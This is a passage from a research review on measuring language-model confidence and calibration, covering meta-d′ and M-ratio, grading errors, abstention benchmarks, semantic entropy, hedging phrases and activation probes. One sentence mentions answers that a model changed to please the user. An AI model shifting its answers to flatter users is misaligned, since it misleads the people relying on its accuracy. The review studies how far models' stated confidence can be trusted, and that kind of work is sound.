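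Servajean and Servajean applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with two possible answers. The models judged whether a film-review sentence was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. Each sentence started a new conversation, and the model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. The first task used 20,000 sentences per model, compared with 10,000 for each of the others, because its d′ was very high and harder to estimate precisely.

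| Model and task | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sentiment | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek, sentiment | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek, speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek, missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral, sentiment | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
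| Mistral, missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios were clearly below 1, so every model's confidence ratings lost some of the information it had used to answer. By AUROC, DeepSeek's ratings were fairly good on sentiment (0.80) and nearly useless on missing words (0.57), but its M-ratio was about the same on both tasks. Its AUROC was lower on missing words because it was much worse at spotting them, a difference the M-ratio corrects for.

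AUROC and M-ratio can rank the same two results in opposite orders. For example, DeepSeek has a higher AUROC on sentiment than Mistral has on speech or writing, but a lower M-ratio. When different models did the same task, the measures mostly agreed, because the models' d′ values were usually similar. So AUROC is reasonable for comparing models of similar accuracy on one set of questions, but it is a poor way to compare one model's self-knowledge across subjects.

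One weakness of the M-ratio is that its calculation assumes the internal evidence follows normal distributions with equal spread. Servajean and Servajean also cite recent work suggesting that the ratio partly depends on task performance and on a general tendency to give high ratings. This last point matters for models because Mistral used essentially only two of the five ratings on some of these tasks.

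### Questions with no two-way choice

The ratio meta-d′/d′ requires two kinds of stimulus, such as dots moving left or right, and two possible responses. Most questions that people ask language models are open-ended, such as "Which city hosted the 1904 Olympics?", and have neither. H and F are undefined for these questions, so d′ and the ratio can't be computed.

Some researchers get around this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of trial. Servajean and Servajean say this is possible but warn that it may violate the method's assumptions. Cacioli rejects it. In a real two-way task, d′ comes from the answers and meta-d′ from the ratings. After the relabelling, both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is close to 1 regardless of the model's ability. An earlier version of Cacioli's study used the ratio this way, and replacing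 it reversed the comparison between models.

The objection also applies to Dai and Wang's M-ratios for different confidence scales, since a school maths problem, for instance, is not a choice between two responses. Lower ECE is therefore a safer basis than M-ratio for their recommendation of a 0 to 20 scale.

Cacioli instead uses a measure from information theory, based on work by Peter Dayan:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

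H(correct) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right before anyone sees its confidence rating. If the model's accuracy is a, this is −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). I(correct; confidence) is the average amount by which seeing the rating reduces that uncertainty. The ratio I(correct; confidence) / H(correct) is 0 if the ratings give no information about whether answers are right, and 1 if they show exactly which answers are right.

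For model A, H(correct) is 0.469 bits. Its rating is always 90%, so knowing the rating doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the ratio is 0. For model B, H(correct) is 0.722 bits. Knowing its rating removes all the uncertainty, so the ratio is 1.

Real models score far below 1, and a score that looks low can still be good. A perfectly calibrated model that rates half its answers at 90% and half at 70% is right 80% of the time, like B, and has an AUROC of 0.66. But a user who sees a rating of 70% is still very unsure about that answer, so the ratio is only 0.06.

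The measure works for any kind of question, but unlike meta-d′, it adjusts only for how often the model is right, not for how much evidence the model had. The ideal dot observer with a d′ of 2 uses all its evidence, so its M-ratio is 1 by definition. It scores only about 0.19 on the information measure, because its noisy sample still leaves much in doubt. A low value could therefore mean that a model judges its own answers badly or that it had little evidence.

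The score also does not depend on whether right or wrong answers get the higher ratings. A model that rated its wrong answers at 95% and its right ones at 60% would still score 1, but its AUROC would be 0, so reporting both measures is useful.

### A finding that came from the grader

All these scores require knowing which answers are right. When there are thousands of open-ended answers, a program usually marks them, and Cacioli's study shows how much can go wrong in the marking.

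The study tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Each model answered 5,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven sampling temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer, so its results are about the models' token probabilities rather than their stated confidence.

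An earlier version of the paper reported that, at a temperature of 1, the more accurate a model was on TriviaQA, the less informative its confidence was. This held across all four models. Mistral was the least accurate and had the most informative confidence.

The grading program accepted an answer if it exactly matched one on a list of correct answers, or if the similarity between the two strings reached a threshold of 0.85. It would accept "St Louis" but reject "The 1904 Olympics were held in St Louis.", which has a similarity to "St Louis" of only 0.33. When Cacioli compared the program's marks with 1,200 human judgements, it had marked wrong 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The models differed greatly in wordiness, and the program wrongly rejected more of the correct answers from the wordier ones.

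Errors on this scale distort every score. Suppose the program had graded models A and B and marked a random 26% of their right answers as wrong. A's measured accuracy would be 67% instead of 90%, and its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.23. B's AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.75, because many answers rated at 95% would count as wrong. If the program missed 53% of right answers, A's ECE would be 0.48. Two equally well-calibrated models could therefore get very different scores just because one answered in full sentences.

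Cacioli changed the program to also accept answers that contained a correct answer. This raised its agreement with human graders from 0.76 to 0.86, while only 1.4% of the marks wrongly changed from incorrect to correct. The table shows the TriviaQA results before and after the change, with the information measure in the last two columns.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information before | Information after |
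|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points, and its confidence went from being the most informative of the four models' to the third most informative. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA, and on Natural Questions it was zero. Cacioli withdrew the claim, which had always been fragile because four models line up in exactly opposite orders by chance one time in 24.

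The grading errors were at least partly systematic, because noise alone would have made Mistral's confidence look less informative. One possible explanation is that Mistral's longer answers also had lower average log-probabilities. A grader that marked long answers wrong would then make low confidence look like a sign of error.

Several findings still held after the correction. Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. For Gemma 2, the measure ranged from 0.079 on those questions to 0.275 on pop culture, so a model can have a good overall score even when its confidence is of little use in one subject. For every model except the base version of Llama, raising the temperature lowered accuracy but hardly changed how informative confidence was.

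The models still differed in whether log-probabilities were more spread out for right or wrong answers. They varied more for right answers in Mistral and for wrong answers in the base Llama. The models ranked in the same order on this measure on both question sets. Neither ECE nor AUROC shows this difference in spread.

Abstention gave the result with the clearest practical use. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base Llama, from 58.4% to 82.8% for the instruction-tuned Llama, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 was the most accurate model when every question had to be answered, but the instruction-tuned Llama overtook it once both could drop half their answers. Ranking the four models by the size of this gain gave the same order as ranking them by the information measure. That is not very surprising, because both describe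 how well the same log-probabilities separate the same right and wrong answers. AUROC also gave the same ranking, so it would have led to the same conclusions as the new measure.

Cacioli writes in the corrected paper that Gemma 2 had the least informative confidence on both question sets, but the paper's figures for Natural Questions are lower for Mistral (0.085) than for Gemma 2 (0.108). The corrected marks also contain errors. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, human graders found that 18.4% of the answers the new program rejected were right, and this rate still varied by a factor of 2.4 between models.

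A study that compares models should therefore have people mark a sample of each model's answers and report the grader's miss rate for each model. An overall agreement figure can hide the differences between models that produced this false result.

### Abstention and calibration in frontier models

For the newest commercial models, developers' figures on factual questions tend to show how often a model declines to answer rather than how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A common source is AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. As *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes it, the test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and a model may decline to answer any of them. Artificial Analysis (2025) computes three scores:

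- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions together.
- The index gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, scaled to run from −100 to 100.

Under the index, an answer with a chance p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so a model should answer only when p is above 0.5. The index therefore measures both knowledge and confidence, but confidence only at that one threshold. If models A and B answered everything, they would score 80 and 60. If B declined the 20 questions it gets wrong, it would also score 80, and the index would not distinguish it from A. But B rates those answers at 60%, so it would answer them if it followed its own ratings. Calibration matters here because the model has to apply the threshold itself,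 with no user to reinterpret its ratings.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Accuracy has since risen substantially. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%, while MiniCPM5-1B, a much smaller model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A low hallucination rate does not show that a model can tell what it knows, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Conversely, *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on both the index and accuracy, but only 15th when models were ranked by how rarely they answered wrongly instead of declining.

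Anthropic publishes more detailed results on the public part of the benchmark. The table uses figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June. Mythos 5's share of right answers and the last two rows are calculated from those figures.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| Wrong | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Declined | 26.6% | 5.7% |
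| Right minus wrong | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 79% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 64% | 78% |

Mythos 5 gave fewer wrong answers than Sonnet 5. But when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining about four times in five, while Sonnet 5 did so only half the time. Sonnet 5 may be the better judge of its own knowledge, or it may just be more cautious, declining many questions it would have got right. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include the answers it would have given to the questions it declined. Anthropic also warns that the second half of Sonnet 5's training run was unhealthy, which may have affected these results.

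Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the model a net score of 0.57. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but within the margin of error. Scores from this card can't be compared with those in the June card, which gives Mythos 5 only 0.53. Anthropic has since released a successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

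The factual accuracy sections of the Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards report right, wrong and declined answers, but not stated confidence or calibration figures. Without a confidence rating for each answer, readers can't compute an ECE, a Brier score or an AUROC. Outside studies such as Kale's report ECE and AUROC for commercial models, but they cover GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Developers could provide the missing data with little extra work by asking for a confidence rating with each answer on the same benchmark, including a best guess for questions the model would otherwise decline.

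## Comparing stated confidence with the model's own spread of answers

Suppose we ask a model ten times where the 1904 Olympics were held, sampling at a temperature above zero. It says St Louis six times, Chicago three times and New York once. If it says it is 60% sure of St Louis, its stated confidence matches how often it gives that answer, and researchers call the statement faithful. A statement of 95% would be unfaithful, even though St Louis is right. The 95% statement would still do better on scores based on correctness, with a Brier penalty of 0.0025 compared with 0.16 for the 60% statement.

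Researchers can measure faithfulness without knowing the correct answer. The spread of answers also helps users judge whether an answer is right. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement among sampled answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning it separated right answers from wrong ones much better. However, it took about ten times as much compute. A model that could accurately state its own spread would give users much of this information in a single reply.

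### Three ways to measure the spread

The answer's log-probability is the signal that takes the least compute, because it needs only one response. It is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. With token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99, as used earlier, "St Louis" has a log-probability of −0.115, or a probability of 0.89. But every extra token lowers the total. A ten-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of only 0.35.

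Averaging the log-probabilities instead, called length normalisation, brings the ten-token sentence back to 0.9. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that this often works but has little theoretical justification. Normalisation assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. On trivia questions, where a few words should be enough, a long answer may be a sign of uncertainty, and normalisation removes that sign.

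Log-probability also mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. A model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" gives each sentence a fairly low probability, even though it has no uncertainty about the capital.

Comparing sampled answers by their meaning avoids this problem. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sample k further answers and count how many contradict the original answer, A:

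conf(A) = 1 − (number of sampled answers that contradict A) / k

In the Olympics example, four of the ten samples contradict St Louis, so the confidence is 0.6. A vaguer sample such as "in Missouri" would not count as a contradiction.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures the spread of the whole distribution. First, they sample several answers. Next, they group the answers that mean the same thing. A smaller language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question, and puts them in one group only if both implications hold. On 300 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, this check was right 93% of the time for one dataset and 96% for another. Finally, they add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups:

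SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94, but merging the first two gives 0.33.

A simpler version, which *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) calls discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in each group instead of token probabilities. For the ten Olympics answers it is

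−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy computed with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 1.10 if the three cities were equally common. Because entropy is not a percentage, we can't compare 0.90 directly with a stated 60%. We can only check whether stated confidence tends to fall as entropy rises.

To estimate semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues average −ln p(c) over the groups they find, giving each group equal weight. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that this would be correct only if the groups had been sampled according to their probabilities. The error can reverse comparisons. If two groups have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the true entropy is 0.50 but the estimate is 0.92. If they have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the true entropy is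 higher, at 0.67, but the estimate is lower, at 0.71. The discrete version does not have this problem.

All measures based on sampling also depend on the number of samples and the temperature. If six out of ten samples say St Louis, the true share could be anywhere between about 31% and 83%, so ten samples are too few to show that a stated 75% is unfaithful. They are enough to reject 95%, because a model that gave St Louis 95% of the time would give it six or fewer times in only about one in a thousand sets of ten. At a temperature of zero, every sample would be the same and the measured confidence would always be 100%.

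### Consistent but wrong

A model that confidently answers Chicago every time is faithful but wrong, and the semantic entropy of its answers is zero. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* therefore limits the method to confabulations, defined as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one try and a wrong variant on the next. If a model has learned a common misconception, it can give the same wrong answer every time, and sampling will not reveal the error.

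Confident errors are common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several experimenters ran GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test. In 28% of cases the model was confidently wrong for every experimenter, and in 50% for at least one. Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini chose option D too rarely regardless of its content, and its accuracy dropped when the options were shuffled. Shuffling the options between samples would help avoid mistaking a preference for a letter for confidence in an answer.

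### Thirty models compared

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with the probability a model gave to its chosen answer. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, including both base models, trained only to predict text, and instruction-tuned models. Each model answered questions from eight classification tasks and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Because the answer options were fixed, the probability was not split among different wordings of the same answer.

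The comparison used three measures. Association is the correlation between stated confidence and internal probability across questions. Magnitude agreement is how close the two values are, measured as a distance on the same scale. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, measured by expected calibration error (ECE). A model whose stated confidence is always 20 points above its internal probability has perfect association but poor magnitude agreement.

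The probabilities and ratings were weakly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.135. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each signal over all the questions in a setting before calculating the correlation, it rose to 0.48. But that only shows that settings with higher probabilities also tend to have higher ratings, and a user deciding which answers to check needs to know how the two vary from question to question.

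| Average over settings | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with internal probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance from internal probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

Instruction-tuned models were clearly worse calibrated, and their ratings were somewhat further from their probabilities. The correlation between ratings and probabilities was slightly higher, but not significantly. Both tended to bunch near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate.

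Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, because a model that gives nearly every answer a 9 or 10 loses most of the differences between its internal states. In their regressions, models with more varied ratings had higher correlations but also larger distances. The average correlation fell from 0.34 for Qwen2.5 to 0.22 for the newer Qwen3, and the ratings of the 14-billion-parameter base model became much less varied.

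Confidence ratings from some frontier models also fall within a narrow range. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could identify a teenager's writing. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Across the six models, stated confidence predicted which model had given it much better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

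Zhang and colleagues also added remarks to the prompts of three models to see whether the user's attitude mattered. Praise such as "You are a genius" raised the average rating from 8.4 to 8.8 and lowered the correlation with internal probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and irrelevant remarks, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, also raised the ratings. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer made no significant difference.

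Asking for a rating did not change accuracy, which is reassuring for studies that request the answer and the rating together. However, with one of the two prompts, asking lowered base models' average probability for their chosen option from 0.62 to 0.57. Instruction-tuned models showed no significant change.

For two tasks with free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues computed semantic entropy from five sampled answers. On TriviaQA, stated confidence tracked semantic entropy better in instruction-tuned models, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.59 among the Llama and Mistral models. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the correlations for the same models were only −0.02 to 0.25. These figures are less reliable than the classification results because the study used the estimator that weights all groups equally, and because the example answers in its prompts carried random confidence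 ratings, which may have led the models to treat the ratings as largely uninformative.

### What "I think" means

To compare hedging phrases with the spread of answers, Yona and colleagues first turned them into numbers. They had a model, Gemini Ultra, judge how likely a reader would think an answer was to be true from its wording alone. They call this decisiveness. For a response with one claim,

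faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

where confidence comes from the contradictions among 20 sampled answers. With a confidence of 0.6, a flat "It was St Louis" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.6. If readers take "It was probably St Louis" to mean 70%, its faithfulness is 0.9.

A model that is nearly always confident can get a high average faithfulness score by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore averaged faithfulness within each of ten confidence bins and weighted the bins equally. A model that never hedges scores 0.5 on this measure.

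They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models did not hedge at all and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions that included many obscure subjects. But a model could beat that score without tracking its uncertainty, because hedging every answer to sound exactly 50% sure would score 0.75. Plots of decisiveness against confidence are therefore better evidence, and they showed only a weak relationship.

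These scores depend on how people understand hedges. A model might use "perhaps" only when it is almost certain, which would mislead readers but still be consistent. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's sampling confidence over all sentences where it used that phrase on a given dataset, and called the result marker internal confidence. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its marker internal confidence is 0.7.

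If a model used "I think" consistently, this value would predict its confidence in new sentences containing the phrase. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. The values also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "I think" expressed more confidence on easy tasks than on hard ones.

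Different phrases often had similar values within a dataset, especially for the largest models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation across phrases was only 8% of the average value. This partly explains the model's small prediction errors, because similar values are easy to predict.

For most models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. Liu and Cohan measured how consistently each model ranked the phrases across datasets, and the average rank correlation was 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13 models. But they had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B.

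Telling models in the prompt that they had good access to their own uncertainty made their hedging phrases even harder to tell apart. Earlier work had found that the same prompt brought these phrases closer to their usual human meanings, so a model can sound better calibrated to readers without using its phrases more distinctly.

### Describing the whole distribution

A single number or hedge describes only one answer. A model could instead summarize its possible answers by writing, "It was probably St Louis, but it could have been Chicago or, less likely, New York." *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for such summaries, based on the idea that a good one should be as informative as the sampled answers.

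To score a model's summary of its possible answers, researchers sample 50 answers from the model, then take another answer and hide one of its words, as in "The Games were held in ___." A second model, the judge, predicts the missing word once from the summary and once from the 50 samples. The score is the distance between the judge's two sets of word probabilities, averaged over many hidden words and answers. A lower score means the summary matches the samples more closely. If the summary mentioned only St Louis, the judge would give St Louis nearly all the probability, whereas with the samples it would give Chicago about 30%.

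The team tested the score on pairs of summaries, one good and one that left out some possibilities or details. The good summary scored better in 93% of pairs, while a language model asked directly to rate the summaries rated it higher in only 47%. The score's rankings also agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as individual raters agreed with one another.

The team then asked 20 models to summarise their own answer distributions on factual questions. The baseline was the greedy answer, which is a good summary when a model gives the same answer every time, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half the questions. Scores in the table are multiplied by 1,000.

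| Model | Greedy answer | Asked for a summary | Reasoned, then summarised | Summarised 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Unaided summaries usually scored worse than the greedy answer. The few that scored better came mostly from small models and gained at most two points. When given 20 of their own sampled answers, nearly all the models wrote summaries that beat the greedy answer. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries scored slightly better than summaries people wrote from its samples. So the models could describe a distribution of answers when shown samples from it, but not reliably without them. Training one model on 10,000 good summaries did not help on new questions.

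The unaided summaries often listed alternatives that the model would rarely give as answers. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries after reasoning mentioned several possibilities 67% of the time when its samples all agreed, and 85% of the time when they differed. Kirchhof and colleagues call the summaries and the spread nearly independent, but the difference suggests that the summaries contained a little information about the spread. The prompt asked for all possible answers, which encourages a model to list alternatives whether or not it would give them.

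The four reasoning models in the study did no better. This qualifies Podolak and Verma's suggestion that a model can learn how many answers it has by writing out alternatives. Those alternatives may help it rate its confidence, but they are not necessarily the answers it would give if asked repeatedly.

### When the model reasons first

In a reasoning model, the probability of the final answer's tokens reflects little of the model's uncertainty. Once the model has written "so the host must have been St Louis", "St Louis" is almost certain to follow, even if the model would have answered "Chicago" on another attempt. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this effect in models that answer questions about images. The more often the reasoning mentioned the final answer, the higher the answer's probability.

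Researchers can look for uncertainty in the reasoning instead. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each token and averages this over the whole text. The average distinguishes correct from incorrect reasoning, but it can hide a few very uncertain steps among many routine ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) therefore tracks uncertainty from token to token and finds that the pattern strongly predicts whether answers to maths and logic problems are correct.

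Sampling can give a misleading confidence score if each new sample starts partway through the original reasoning. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which the model must say where a character would look for a logbook that was moved without his knowledge. QwQ-32B gave the wrong answer after brief reasoning and received a sampling confidence of 1.000, while DeepSeek-R1-8B gave the right answer after long reasoning and received only 0.535. The low score may reflect many small changes of direction in the long reasoning rather than doubt about the answer. To measure the spread of a model's final answers, a researcher has to rerun the model from the question each time and compare only the answers it reaches.

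## Reading confidence from the model's activations

To measure how much a model's answers vary, we have to run it many times. Anyone who can record the model's activations can instead train a probe, a small classifier or regression that estimates from a single run whether the answer will be right. The probe may detect information that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect.

### Training a probe

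Suppose we have a few thousand questions with known answers. We run the model on each one and record its activations at one layer and one token. A common choice is the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the question but has not started answering. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, this gives 3,584 numbers per question, which we write as a vector h. We then let the model answer, and label the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

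The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each of the 3,584 numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit the labels, with a penalty on large weights. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further h lies along it, the higher the probe's estimate. To predict a graded quantity, such as the share of 50 attempts that succeed, researchers use ridge regression, which predicts the number directly and also penalizes large weights.

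The correctness labels used to train a probe can be wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a small reasoning model on school maths problems. With a limit of 224 tokens per answer, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct. Many answers labelled wrong at the lower limit had only been cut off, so a probe trained on those labels would partly learn to predict long solutions.

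The probe must then be tested on questions it has not seen, so all answers to the same question must go in either the training data or the test data, not both. Kirin traces inflated results in an earlier paper to a split that put material from the same question in both sets. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, divide the questions into five groups and score each group with a probe trained on the other four. They also choose the strength of the penalty without using the group they are scoring.

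Predicting correctness in a new domain is a harder test for probes, and the results are mixed. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions, using activations taken before the model answered. The probes also predicted whether models would answer correctly on other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. But Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between factual questions, biology and maths.

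Two domains may have something in common even when a probe trained on one fails on the other. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on ordinary facts did little better than chance at detecting answers that a model had changed to please the user, but one probe trained on all the domains together worked well on each. Anyone using a probe in a new domain should therefore plan to label some answers there.

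### Controls

A probe can get a high AUROC even on held-out questions because the answer is already in the text. Kirin first read the activations just before the line where the model gives its final answer, and later found that 56% of the responses already contained the correct conclusion by then. The probe might have been checking a finished answer instead of predicting one. When Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from responses that did not yet contain a conclusion, the AUROC was 0.758 on logic puzzles, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities.

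Base rates can also explain a probe's high accuracy. If a model gets 90% of questions right, a probe that always predicts "right" is 90% accurate, which is one reason to report AUROC. A subtler problem is that a probe can do well by recognising hard topics, since the activations certainly encode what a question is about. Researchers can check for this by measuring how well topic, question length and similar features predict correctness without any activations.

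The benefit of using activations varies widely between studies. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's code would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to signals from the model's output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060.

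Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. Kirin's probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of such comparisons, though there were only 73 pairs. A language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so the text also contained much of the information.

Training a probe on shuffled labels checks whether the procedure itself produces good scores. A probe with 3,584 weights can fit almost any labels on a few hundred examples, including random ones, but a probe trained on random labels should score about 0.5 on new questions. A higher score means that information about the test questions has leaked into training.

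Shuffling all the labels at random can miss some shortcuts a probe might use. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where it had to answer at once, and trained probes to predict which copies would produce the right answer. Copies from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, they shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on these shuffled labels averaged 0.55, while probes trained on the real labels averaged 0.84.

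### Accuracy and stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes to investigate why models' stated confidence matches their accuracy so poorly. They prompted open models for only a solution, only their confidence that they could solve the problem, or both (the joint prompt). They measured empirical accuracy as the share of 50 attempts that were correct, and recorded activations at the last token of the prompt.

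With the solution-only prompt, a direction at layer 21 of the base Qwen2.5-7B model tracked empirical accuracy with a correlation of 0.80. Before the model had written anything, and without any mention of confidence, its activations therefore gave a good estimate of how often it would succeed. Some of this correlation may come from the difficulty of the problems.

They also trained probes to predict stated confidence. On test questions, the accuracy probes reached an R² of 0.55 and the confidence probes 0.85, where R² is the share of the variation that a probe predicts. They then compared the weight vectors of the two kinds of probe by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it when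 stating its confidence.

### What orthogonal weights can show

Two unrelated vectors should have a cosine near zero. For random vectors in d dimensions, the cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. With 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.017, and the largest of 28 such cosines, one for each of the model's layers, would typically be close to 0.04. The result is therefore about what we would expect by chance.

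Comparing the directions of the accuracy and confidence probes still gives some information, because probes can align when their targets are similar. Azizian and colleagues found a cosine above 0.7 between correctness probes for two sets of factual questions in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. We can conclude that the accuracy and confidence probes use different weights, but not that the quantities they estimate are unrelated.

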